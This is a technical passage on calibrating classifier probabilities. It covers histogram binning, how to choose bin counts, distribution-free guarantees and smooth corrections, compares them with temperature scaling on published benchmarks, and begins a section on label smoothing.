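Histogram binning replaces a classifier's probabilities with frequencies counted on calibration data. Unlike temperature scaling, it does not assume a formula relating the probabilities to the frequencies, so it can lower some confidences while raising others.

*Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) introduced the method for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat a case's attributes as independent within each class. They therefore double-count evidence from overlapping attributes, such as a person's income and postcode, which pushes the probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Because naive Bayes usually still ranks cases well, Zadrozny and Elkan used its ranking to group the cases and replaced only the probabilities.

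One test of histogram binning used records from a charity that paid $0.68 for each letter asking for a donation. Writing to someone who would give $13.60 pays only if the chance of a donation exceeds 5 per cent, so the charity needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. On 96,367 test records, decisions based on the raw probabilities earned $9,531, less than the $10,560 from writing to everyone. Histogram binning with ten bins raised the profit to $14,642. The Brier score fell only from 0.1011 to 0.0953, while a constant forecast of the overall donation rate scored 0.0960.

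### Counting positives in bins

Histogram binning can correct a two-class classifier's predicted probability of the positive class. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and puts each calibration example into the bin that contains its predicted probability. The share of positives in a bin becomes the corrected probability for every later prediction that falls there. Guo and colleagues note that this share is the constant with the lowest squared error on the bin's examples. It also has the lowest log loss.

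Suppose an overconfident classifier has made predictions for 250 calibration examples, and the engineer sorts them into five bins of 50.

| Raw probability | Examples | Positives | Corrected probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.04 | 50 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.04–0.25 | 50 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.25–0.80 | 50 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 0.80–0.97 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.97–1.00 | 50 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

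A new case with a raw probability of 0.93 gets a corrected probability of 0.76. The standard error is the typical difference, due to chance, between a bin's observed share and its true rate. For a bin with m examples and a true rate r, it is √(r(1 − r)/m). If the true rate in the fourth bin is 0.8, the standard error is 0.057, and about 95 per cent of calibration sets of this size would give an observed share between 0.69 and 0.91.

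Zadrozny and Elkan reused their training data instead of holding out a calibration set. This did little harm because naive Bayes had almost the same Brier score on the training data (0.1009) as on the test data. But if a neural network had fitted its training data completely, the share of positives would be 0 or 1 in nearly every bin.

Held-out data can also produce such extreme shares. If the true rate in a bin is 0.02, 50 examples have a 36 per cent chance of containing no positives. The corrected probability is then 0, and a later positive case in that bin has an infinite log loss. Zadrozny and Elkan faced the same problem with decision trees, where each leaf is also a group of examples with an observed rate. Their solution, which also works for bins, was to replace k/n, for k positives among n examples, with (k + bm)/(n + m), where b is the overall rate of positives and m sets the strength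 of the smoothing. With b = 0.05 and m = 200, a leaf with no positives among 50 examples gets 0.04.

### Equal width or equal count

Bins can have equal widths, such as 0.0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or equal numbers of calibration examples, as in the table. Zadrozny and Elkan used equal counts, and later authors have used both.

The choice matters most for confident networks. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), a ResNet-50 gave nearly 92 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images a confidence of at least 0.9. With ten equal-width bins and 5,000 calibration images with the same distribution of confidences, about 4,600 images would fall in the top bin. Confidences of 0.91 and 0.9999 would receive the same corrected value, while the other nine bins would share about 400 images and some might be empty.

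Ten equal-count bins would hold 500 images each, so no bin would be short of data. But the lowest bin would contain all 400 images with a confidence below 0.9, along with 100 images with higher confidence. The bins would therefore separate the confident predictions finely but assign all the doubtful ones the same calibrated confidence, although these are often the cases a reviewer most needs to tell apart.

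### Few bins or many

A bin with more examples has a smaller sampling error, but it also groups cases with different true rates. If the true rate rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the sorted predictions, and 1,000 calibration examples are split into equal-count bins, we can calculate both errors as average squared errors.

| Bins | Examples per bin | Sampling error | Error from merging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
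| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.08333 | 0.08358 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00085 | 0.00333 | 0.00418 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00168 | 0.00083 | 0.00251 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.00834 | 0.00003 | 0.00837 |

With n examples and B bins, the sampling error adds about B/(6n) to the calibration error, and the merging adds about 1/(12B²) to the refinement error. The sum of these two terms is lowest when B³ = n, which gives ten bins for 1,000 examples and twenty for 8,000.

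In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) proved a more general version for equal-count bins. They assumed that the true rate never falls as the prediction rises and that it doesn't change too quickly between neighbouring cases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best number of bins under their bound grows in proportion to n^(1/3), and the total squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). The best number of bins therefore doubles when there is about eight times as much data. The constant of proportionality depends on how steeply the true rate rises, so n^(1/3) is only a starting point for choosing the number of bins.

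### Ties and reversals

Binning turns a continuous score into a step function with at most as many values as there are bins. In the example with 250 cases, a raw probability of 0.79 becomes 0.48, while 0.81 and 0.96 both become 0.76. A small change in the raw probability can therefore move the output by 0.28, while larger changes within a bin have no effect.

Histogram binning gives every case in a bin the same prediction, so those cases can no longer be told apart. This can do damage that temperature scaling avoids in two-class tasks. Berta and colleagues point out that a correction leaves the refinement error unchanged if it maps different predictions to different values, but can raise it otherwise. Suppose half the cases in the fourth bin have a true rate of 0.66 and the other half 0.86. Predicting these two rates would give an expected squared error of 0.1724 on the bin. Predicting 0.76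 for all of the cases raises the error to 0.1824, even though 0.76 is perfectly calibrated.

In the charity example, ten equal-count bins give the same probability to everyone in the tenth of people most likely to donate. If the charity could afford to write to only 3 per cent of its list, it would have to choose among that tenth at random or go back to the raw scores.

Binning can also reverse the order of cases. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that a correction preserves the ranking, apart from ties, if it never decreases as the prediction rises. Histogram binning does not enforce this. If two neighbouring bins of 50 examples have true rates of 0.78 and 0.82, the lower bin will have the higher observed rate about a quarter of the time by chance. Larger bins make such reversals rarer, as long as the true rates rise with the prediction.

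### More than two classes

With K classes, the usual one-versus-rest approach treats the problem as K separate yes-or-no problems. The engineer builds one table of bins for each class, counting images of that class as positives and all others as negatives. A new image gets one rate from each table. These rates may not add up to one, so the engineer divides each by their sum.

The logits (4, 2, 0) from earlier give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Suppose the bins containing them have rates of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05. These rates sum to 0.95, so dividing each by 0.95 gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. Temperature scaling could not produce exactly this result, because it raises the odds between every pair of classes to the same power, and here the powers differ.

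Histogram binning can change the predicted class because each class has its own table. If the raw probabilities are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, the first class might fall into a bin with a rate of 0.35 and the second into one with a rate of 0.45. The prediction then switches from the first class to the second. This corrects an error if the network's probabilities for the first class are too high, but the switch may also come from sampling error in the bin rates. Guo and colleagues found that binning methods tended to reduce accuracy by changing predictions.

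The problem grows with the number of classes. With 5,000 calibration images in 100 equally common classes, each class has only 50 positives. If each class's table has 15 equal-count bins, the top bin holds 333 images, so its rate cannot exceed 50/333, or 0.15, however confident the network is. An image with raw probabilities of 0.90 for one class and 0.05 for another may well fall into the top bin of both. The prediction would then depend only on the two bins' rates, which might be 0.13 and 0.14, and not on the large difference between the raw probabilities. Dividing by the sum restores a high confidence only if the rates of all the other classes are close to zero.

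An engineer can avoid these changes by binning only the confidence of the predicted class and counting correct predictions as positives. This keeps the predictions and accuracy the same, but it doesn't estimate the probabilities of the other classes. A variant keeps a separate table for each predicted class.

Because the tables consist of counts, several organisations can build them together without sharing individual records. Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-Hoc Calibration*, simulated this on CIFAR-10 images with 100 participants, each sending only its counts of positives and negatives per class and bin. When the participants held very different mixes of classes and the tables included only a few rounds of contributions, simple binning substantially lowered overall accuracy. The observed rates reflected the mix of classes in the counts, which differed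 from the mix in the test data.

### Guarantees without a model of the data

The sampling error of a bin has a known upper limit that holds for any classifier and any relation between its outputs and the true classes. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) used this limit in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* to prove a calibration guarantee for two-class tasks. The guarantee assumes only that the calibration examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

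Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often an average of m yes-or-no outcomes misses the true rate by more than ε. The chance is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). With B bins, the chance that at least one of them misses by more than ε is at most B times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2B/δ) / (2m) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, every bin's corrected probability is then within ε of its true rate. The ECE is an average of these gaps, so it is also at most ε.

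Equal-count binning uses the same data to choose the boundaries and to calculate the rates, so the examples in a bin might not be independent. Earlier proofs avoided this problem by splitting the calibration set in two. Gupta and Ramdas showed that, once the boundary values are fixed, the other examples between two boundaries behave like independent draws from that range. It is therefore enough to leave out the examples that define the boundaries, so m becomes the number of examples per bin, rounded down, minus one. The original method keeps the boundary examples, and its guarantee has a small extra term of one divided by the rounded-down number per bin.

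With ten bins, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the original method needs 2,900 calibration examples. It needs 1,500 for the weaker guarantee that a randomly chosen new case has a 0.9 probability of falling into a bin whose estimate is within 0.1 of its true rate. By one calculation, the earlier proof for split data required about 17,500 examples for this weaker guarantee.

Results on real data can be better than the worst case. When the task was to predict default from credit-card customers' records, the unsplit method met the weaker target with 500 examples and the split method with 1,000. In the table of 250 cases, the guarantee for all five bins at once is a loose ±0.24, while each standard error is 0.07 or less.

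Gupta and Ramdas suggest using the formula to choose the number of bins, weighing ε against the loss of detail. Their examples are 5 bins for 1,000 examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. The 5 bins for 1,000 examples are half the number that minimised the total error in the calculation above, because the formula limits the error in the worst bin and not just the average. The formula does not measure the loss of detail, so a single bin with 150 examples meets the target of 0.1 even though it gives every case the same probability.

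The independence requirement also excludes some common data. In image segmentation, a classifier labels every pixel, and neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so a million pixels from a few images contain far less information than a million independent cases. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) extends the guarantees to this setting by including the dependence between pixels in the bound.

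Temperature scaling cannot have a guarantee of this kind. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved that if a correction's outputs fill a continuous range, calibration cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the distribution, even with unlimited calibration data. This is because almost no output value occurs twice. Under one possible distribution, half of the examples at every output value are positive. Under another, half the values always go with positives and the other half always with negatives, in an extremely fine and irregular pattern. A finite sample from one looks like a sample from the other, but a corrected probability of 0.5 is perfect under the first distribution and wrong by 0.5 everywhere under the second.

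Few people expect real classifiers to behave like the second world. Temperature scaling may still calibrate well, but the result shows that any claim that it does depends on an assumption, such as that the true rate changes smoothly with the output.

### Why binning cannot verify a continuous correction

The same difficulty arises when bins are used to measure calibration error. Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, sampling error aside, binning never overstates the calibration error and can greatly understate it, as the single wide bin did in the ECE example. For any fixed set of bins, they constructed data, much like the irregular world just described, on which the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

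They then looked for hidden error in a real network. They fitted Platt scaling to a VGG16 with 64.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, using 20,000 images, then chose the bins on 5,000 and measured the error on 25,000. The calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but was at least twice as large with more bins. These errors are square roots of average squared gaps, so they are not directly comparable with ECE.

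Using more bins can reveal calibration error that wider bins hide, but it also increases the sampling error. With 100 bins of 250 test images each and true rates near 0.8, a perfectly calibrated classifier would appear to have a calibration error of about 0.025. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) expresses this trade-off as a signal-to-noise ratio. For a given number of test cases and a small calibration error, once the bins are fine enough to reveal the error, quadrupling the number of bins halves the ratio.

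Kumar and colleagues recommend a method from weather forecasting, which subtracts the expected sampling error from each bin's squared gap between the predicted probability and the observed rate. For a bin with n test cases and an observed rate y, the correction is y(1 − y)/(n − 1). If a classifier predicts 0.80 for 50 test cases and the observed rate is 0.76, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0037. The corrected value is negative, so the bin gives no evidence of miscalibration. With this correction, the number of test cases needed to estimate a given calibration error grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in direct proportion to it.

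The correction removes noise but cannot detect errors that cancel within a bin. Histogram binning avoids that problem because it outputs only a few distinct values. A tester can count how many of the cases given a probability of 0.76 are positive, without having to group different predictions.

### Scaling first and binning afterwards

Kumar and colleagues combined scaling with histogram binning in a method they call the scaling-binning calibrator. It divides the calibration set into three parts. It fits a smooth correction, such as Platt scaling, on the first part and uses the second to choose bins that contain equal numbers of corrected probabilities. The output for each bin is the average corrected probability of the examples from the third part that fall in it, whereas histogram binning would use the share of those examples that are positive.

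Averaging probabilities is more precise than averaging labels because probabilities vary much less within a bin. Labels are zeros and ones, so if the true rate is 0.8, their standard deviation is 0.4 and the average of 50 has a standard error of 0.057. Corrected probabilities spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85 have a standard deviation of 0.029, so the average of 50 has a standard error of 0.004.

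Scaling-binning needs less data than histogram binning. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching a calibration error of ε with B bins takes about B/ε² examples for histogram binning and 1/ε² + B for scaling-binning. With 100 bins and an ε of 0.05, these formulas give 40,000 and 500. These figures illustrate how the requirements grow and are not literal sample sizes.

The saving depends on the smooth correction. The theorem limits the squared calibration error to twice that of the best function in the chosen family, plus ε². If no function in the family fits, more data will not remove the error, whereas the outputs of histogram binning would still approach the true rate in each bin. The result is therefore less general than Gupta and Ramdas's guarantee. But a tester can detect this failure, because the final outputs again take only B values.

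In an experiment with 1,000 CIFAR-10 calibration images and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a calibration error 35 per cent lower than histogram binning. This setting strongly favours scaling-binning, since each bin contained only about ten images. In experiments on artificial data, the squared calibration error of histogram binning grew almost in proportion to the number of bins, while that of scaling-binning hardly changed.

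### Isotonic regression and Bayesian binning

Isotonic regression, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed for calibration in 2002, determines the bins from the data and ensures that the corrected probability never falls as the predicted probability rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error on the calibration set. One way to compute it is to sort the examples by predicted probability, put each in its own bin, and merge neighbouring bins whenever the lower one has the higher rate of positives. If five sorted examples have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are out of order, so their bins merge and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

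The example also shows two weaknesses. Merged cases still get the same probability, and the bins at the ends can be very small, which leads to corrected probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. According to *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the known guarantees for isotonic regression that make no assumption about the distribution are asymptotic, meaning they apply as the calibration set grows without limit. A variant called centred isotonic regression replaces the steps with connected straight lines.

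*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), a method for two-class tasks that removes the need to choose a single number of bins. BBQ divides the calibration set into bins in many ways and averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each division by how probable it makes the observed labels. If a division into five bins gives a case 0.76 and has a weight of 0.6, and a division into ten gives 0.70 and has a weight of 0.4, the corrected probability is 0.736. Because the divisions have different boundaries, the averaged function has more and smaller steps than a single histogram. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, compared with temperature scaling, BBQ took roughly a thousand times as long, while histogram binning and isotonic regression took about ten times as long.

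## Temperature scaling and binning compared on the same data

### The comparison of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling and the binning methods on 19 network-dataset pairs, 15 with images and four with text. For each pair, the training, calibration and test data came from the same source, which is the easiest setting for correcting calibration. The calibration sets ranged from 872 sentences from film reviews to 25,000 ImageNet photographs. Histogram binning used one table per class. They measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

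The table gives seven of the 19 results. Birds contains photographs of 200 species, and Stanford Cars contains photographs of 196 car models. A small text network classified the articles in 20 News, which has 20 topics, and Reuters, which has eight. Temperature scaling cannot change the error rate, so the last two columns show how binning affected it.

| Data and network | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, histogram binning | Error rate, uncorrected | Error rate, histogram binning |
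|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.1653 | 0.0126 | 0.0266 | 27.8% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.0460 | 0.0083 | 0.0058 | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.0628 | 0.0199 | 0.0452 | 22.6% | 48.3% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 0.0919 | 0.0185 | 0.0434 | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-50 | 0.0430 | 0.0235 | 0.0174 | 14.3% | 16.2% |
| 20 News, text network | 0.0802 | 0.0411 | 0.0360 | 20.1% | 25.1% |
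| Reuters, text network | 0.0085 | 0.0091 | 0.0175 | 3.0% | 7.8% |

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than histogram binning on 14 of the 19 pairs. Histogram binning did better on the other five, by small margins of at most 0.0061. Three of those five were image networks, although Guo and colleagues, who reported these figures, wrote that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks.

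On Reuters, both methods raised the ECE, though temperature scaling raised it by only 0.0006. The network was already close to calibrated, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the way they split the data or chose the bins may have affected the measurement. Temperature scaling slightly lowered the log loss, from 0.102 to 0.099, which supports this explanation for its higher ECE. Histogram binning raised the log loss to 0.240.

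The lost accuracy is a larger problem for binning than the differences in ECE. On ImageNet, binning more than doubled the DenseNet's error rate. The ECE still fell, because it compares the confidence of the new predictions with their accuracy. A classifier that is wrong half the time has a low ECE if its confidence is usually about 0.5.

Most of this loss of accuracy fits the earlier explanation that a binning table for one class among many is fitted to very few positives. In the results table, binning added 32 percentage points to the error rate on Birds, where the calibration set held about 14 images per class. It added 26 points on ImageNet, with 25 images per class, 7 on CIFAR-100, with 50, and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, with 500. Stanford Cars fits less well, because it had only about 20 images per class but its error rose by just 2 points. Binning only the confidence of the predicted class would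 have avoided all of the added error.

The two methods differ much more clearly in log loss than in ECE. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss on all 19 pairs, and always to a lower value than histogram binning did. Histogram binning lowered the ECE on 17 pairs but raised the log loss on 13.

The choice of measure even changes the ranking of the binning methods. Histogram binning had a lower ECE than isotonic regression on 15 pairs, which Guo and colleagues took as further evidence that simple corrections work best, but it had a higher log loss on 17 pairs.

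### CalArena's measure of improvement

*CalArena*, the benchmark that Berta and colleagues published in 2026, is far larger, with 1,791 experiments. Each experiment consists of one model's saved predictions on one dataset. Most of the data are tabular, meaning rows of attributes such as a customer's age and income. Eight classical models, including logistic regression and several kinds of decision-tree ensemble, account for 1,352 experiments, eleven newer tabular models for 398, and image networks for 41.

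Berta and colleagues score a correction by how much it lowers the Brier score on the test data:

improvement = average Brier score before correction − average Brier score after correction.

No correction that uses only the classifier's outputs can lower the refinement error, so a positive improvement must come from a lower calibration error. If the correction merges cases that the classifier had separated, the refinement error rises and the improvement shrinks or becomes negative.

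In the introduction's example with 100 predictions, correcting only the overconfident group gives an improvement of 0.0060, while replacing every confidence with the base rate gives −0.0036. Both corrections lower ECE from 0.06 to zero, so ECE does not distinguish them.

The main rankings use the win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats on an experiment, averaged over experiments. Most comparisons have 20 entrants, including the uncorrected model, so a method that beats 12 of the other 19 in one experiment has a win rate of 0.63 for that experiment. Using win rates prevents a few badly calibrated models from dominating the result, but a tiny advantage counts the same as a large one, so Berta and colleagues also report the average improvements.

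### Where temperature scaling and binning finished

The next table gives the average improvement in Brier score, with each method's rank by that average in brackets. The rankings cover 10 methods on ImageNet and 20 on the other data. Both forms of histogram binning had a target of ten bins and used the one-versus-rest approach on tasks with more than two classes.

| Data | Experiments | Temperature scaling | Equal-width bins | Equal-count bins | Uncorrected model |
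|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models, two classes | 832 | +0.0024 (11) | +0.0008 (16) | −0.0044 (20) | 0 (18) |
| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | +0.0014 (11) | −0.0002 (18) | −0.0030 (20) | 0 (17) |
| Image networks, two classes | 13 | +0.0281 (12) | +0.0036 (19) | +0.0260 (14) | 0 (20) |
| Classical tabular models, more classes | 520 | +0.0041 (11) | −0.0013 (18) | −0.0439 (20) | 0 (15) |
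| Newer tabular models, more classes | 84 | −0.0002 (10) | −0.0042 (19) | −0.0181 (20) | 0 (6) |
| Image networks, more classes | 20 | +0.0409 (8) | +0.0029 (15) | −0.0510 (19) | 0 (18) |
| ImageNet networks, 1,000 classes | 8 | +0.0032 (3) | −0.1104 (9) | −0.6506 (10) | 0 (6) |

Temperature scaling beat both histogram methods on all seven sets of data. Equal-count bins did worse than no correction on six of them, and equal-width bins did worse on four. Equal-width bins came closest to temperature scaling on the two-class tabular sets, trailing by 0.0016 on both. Equal-count bins came closest on image networks with two classes, trailing by 0.0021, but that difference is well within the uncertainty because there were only 13 experiments on those networks.

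Temperature scaling was nevertheless only a middling method outside ImageNet. The best methods were mostly smooth corrections somewhat more flexible than temperature scaling. For two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling applied to logits, and beta calibration had the highest win rates averaged over the three sets of data. Quadratic scaling adds a constant and a squared term to the scaled logit. Beta calibration resembles Platt scaling but gives separate weights to ln p and ln(1 − p). For more than two classes, extensions of temperature scaling with separate parameters for each class did best, and structured matrix scaling ranked first.

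The size of the gains depended far more on the kind of data than on which of the better methods was used. On multiclass image networks, the best method had a win rate of nearly 0.95, while the uncorrected models were below 0.2. On classical two-class tabular models, the best method reached only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for no correction. For both two-class tabular sets, the 95 per cent interval around every method's average improvement included zero.

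The gains were small partly because most of the classical tabular models had little calibration error to remove. Their developers had stopped training when validation log loss was lowest, which limits the overconfidence described in the introduction. On the newer tabular models with more than two classes, the best correction lowered the Brier score by an average of only 0.0003, so it is reasonable to leave such a model uncorrected.

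Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth corrections outperform binning. They illustrate this with centred isotonic regression, which replaces the steps of isotonic regression with connected lines. Its average improvement was larger than that of ordinary isotonic regression on all four tabular datasets and on ImageNet, but smaller on the other two image datasets. Smoothness therefore seems to improve corrections overall, though not on every dataset.

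The benchmark may also understate how well histogram binning can perform, because it uses ten bins throughout, even though the best number grows with the size of the calibration set. Tuning the number of bins probably would not close the gap with temperature scaling, since BBQ, which averages over many numbers of bins, had a smaller average improvement than temperature scaling on every set where both ran.

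### Why ECE and the Brier score disagree

On both two-class tabular sets, the four methods that reduced ECE the most were the two forms of histogram binning, BBQ and the hybrid scaling-binning method. By Brier score, these four ranked between 15th and 20th. Temperature scaling ranked 11th by Brier score on both sets, but 18th and 16th by ECE.

ECE favours binning partly because the two calculations are similar. Histogram binning sets each output to the frequency observed in a group of cases, and ECE measures how closely outputs and frequencies agree on average within groups. The Brier score penalises merging different cases into one group, but ECE does not.

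In the earlier bin, where half the cases had a true rate of 0.66 and half 0.86, histogram binning predicted 0.76 for all of them. Suppose a smooth correction predicts 0.68 for the first half and 0.84 for the second. With unlimited test data, the binned output has an ECE of zero and the smooth output 0.02. But the expected squared error is 0.1824 for the binned output and 0.1728 for the smooth one. The smooth output is also better for deciding which cases to treat first, despite its higher ECE.

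On ImageNet, equal-count binning lowered the average accuracy by 74 percentage points, which made the classifiers useless, yet it also lowered the average ECE by 0.028. Each class accounts for about a thousandth of the images, but its top bin holds a tenth of all images, so the rate at which images in that bin belong to the class cannot exceed about 0.01. An average image falls into the top bin of 100 classes, all with similar rates, so the predicted class is largely a matter of chance. The classifier is almost always wrong, but its confidence is also very low, so confidence nearly matches accuracy.

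Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026, *Classifier Calibration at Scale*) found the same weakness when they ranked 21 uncorrected classifiers on two-class tabular tasks. One of the classifiers always predicted the overall frequency of the positive class. It had the best average rank on an index related to ECE, but on log loss it tended to beat only three of the others.

Two proper losses can also rank methods differently, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. In the 2,184 two-class tabular experiments described earlier, Berta and colleagues found that isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.0018 for temperature scaling. But isotonic regression raised the log loss by 0.091, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.014. The increase comes from the zero probabilities mentioned earlier. Smoothing the rates would remove them, so the log loss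 figures partly reflect the standard implementation and exaggerate the weakness of isotonic regression.

Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score for their main ranking because log loss can be infinite. Using a proper loss also means that they test the probabilities for all classes. They acknowledge that a user who needs only a calibrated confidence for the predicted class might reasonably rank the methods differently.

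### The case for binning

The Brier score shows that a correction helped, but not how much calibration error remains. Unlike temperature scaling, histogram binning offers the guarantee and the easily checked outputs described earlier. Someone who has to certify that a stated probability of 0.9 means about 0.9 may accept some loss of refinement to get them.

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* makes this case with experiments on nine collections of images, including skin lesions, breast ultrasound scans and street scenes. The task is to decide whether each pixel belongs to the object of interest. The study compares equal-count binning with six other corrections on two tests. The first measures the share of pixels whose corrected probability is within a chosen distance of the observed frequency. The second is stricter and requires every bin to be within that distance.

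On the first test, binning did better than most other methods, although isotonic regression, beta calibration and logistic scaling came close on most datasets. Temperature scaling did poorly on several datasets. On the strict test, only binning kept all errors below 0.1 with a probability above 90 per cent. The study used five random splits of the data, so this means binning succeeded on all five. Using more bins made the results slightly less reliable, because each bin held fewer pixels.

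However, the strict test gives binning an advantage because it compares each pixel's probability with the observed frequency in the pixel's whole bin. Suppose the true rates in a bin run from 0.3 to 0.7 and average 0.5. A perfectly calibrated smooth correction gives some of its pixels a probability of 0.7, which the test counts as an error of 0.2. Histogram binning gives all of them about 0.5, so its measured error is close to zero. Neither test measures the refinement that binning loses.

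Temperature scaling's poor results on the milder test are harder to dismiss. In two-class tasks, logistic scaling differs from temperature scaling only by adding a constant to the log-odds, and it did about as well as binning on most datasets. Temperature scaling therefore probably did poorly because it lacks this constant, which a user can add while keeping the correction smooth.

### Tabular models that need a shift

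A missing constant could also explain why temperature scaling failed on some tabular data. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared three corrections on the five best classifiers for a standard dataset used to predict which telephone customers will cancel. Temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with class weights, which make mistakes on the rarer class count for more. Over 15 random seeds, isotonic regression gave the best ECE and Brier score on four of the five classifiers. Platt scaling halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models but made some well-calibrated ones slightly worse.

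The study attributes the failure to the weights pushing the predictions into two separate clusters. The effect of weighting on the log-odds suggests why a single temperature cannot correct the predictions. If each cancellation counts three times in training, a model that minimises the weighted log loss predicts odds three times too high. A customer with a true probability of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, gets a predicted probability of 0.5. The logit is then zero, and dividing it by any temperature leaves it unchanged. Platt scaling can subtract ln 3 from every logit and restore the correct probability.

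Corrections that include a constant do not always help either. Manokhin and Grønhaug did not test temperature scaling or histogram binning, but in their experiments beta calibration lowered log loss in 67 per cent of cases and Platt scaling in 50 per cent. Isotonic regression raised log loss slightly on average. Some of the strongest models generally ranked higher without any correction, including CatBoost (a tree ensemble) and TabICL (a network pretrained for tabular data).

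### Small calibration sets

Temperature scaling needs less calibration data than binning because it uses every example to fit a single number, the temperature. Suppose 1,000 calibration images all have the logits (4, 2, 0) and their classes occur in the proportions used earlier, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The standard error of 1/T is about 0.024, so the corrected confidence would lie between 0.64 and 0.69 in about 95 per cent of calibration sets. With ten equal-count bins, each rate comes from 100 images, and the corresponding range for a bin with a true rate of 0.67 is 0.58 to 0.76. This advantage depends on one temperature suiting all the images, since more data will not correct a mistake in the formula.

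A test on a real network also favours temperature scaling when data are scarce. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) compared temperature scaling with two more flexible corrections, neither of them histogram binning, on a small Swin transformer and CIFAR-10. It fitted each correction on random subsets of 5,000 calibration images, tested it on the same 5,000 images every time, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

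| Correction | ECE with 5,000 calibration images | ECE with 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.0106 | 0.0244 |
| First flexible method (MEC) | 0.0103 | 0.0353 |
| Second flexible method (AR-CondCal) | 0.0114 | 0.0342 |

The three methods performed almost equally with 5,000 images, but the flexible ones worsened more as the number of images fell. Even with a single temperature, ECE more than doubled.

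*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) showed the same dependence in experiments on artificial data with a known best temperature. The experiments used calibration sets of 128 to 8,192 examples and repeated each setting 500 times. As the set grew, both the error in 1/T and the excess log loss fell. The excess loss should fall faster than the error in 1/T, because the loss curve is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the temperature adds very little loss.

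Small calibration sets also make binning more likely to reverse the order of cases. According to *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025), most nonparametric calibration methods share this problem and use data inefficiently.

When labelled data are limited, enlarging the calibration set shrinks the training set. Manokhin and Grønhaug note that their comparisons mix the effect of calibration with the effect of losing training data, since each corrected model was trained on less data than its uncorrected counterpart. Some of the harm they measured may therefore come from the smaller training set. A method that needs only a few hundred calibration examples leaves more data for training, which can also reduce the refinement error.

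## Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training targets so that the network itself learns to predict less extreme probabilities. The usual target gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a little of the true class's probability and spreads it over all the classes.

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* to reduce overfitting, not to improve calibration. They derived it from "label dropout", in which a random class sometimes replaces the true label during training. Label smoothing averages over these replacements instead of making them at random. On ImageNet it lowered their network's error rate from 23.1 to 22.8 per cent. Researchers later used it in speech recognition and translation, and *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label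 Smoothing* (2025) applies it to language models.

### The smoothed target

With K classes and a smoothing strength of α, the target for class k is

q_k = (1 − α) · [k is the true class] + α/K,

where the bracket equals 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01.

A second convention spreads α over the wrong classes only, which gives the true class 0.90 and each wrong class 0.011. A strength of α under the first convention equals α(K − 1)/K under the second. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes, but with two classes, α = 0.1 gives the true class 0.95 under the first convention and 0.90 under the second. Authors sometimes mix the two. For example, the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) prints the first formula but describes α as the probability given to the wrong classes.

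### A finite gap between the logits

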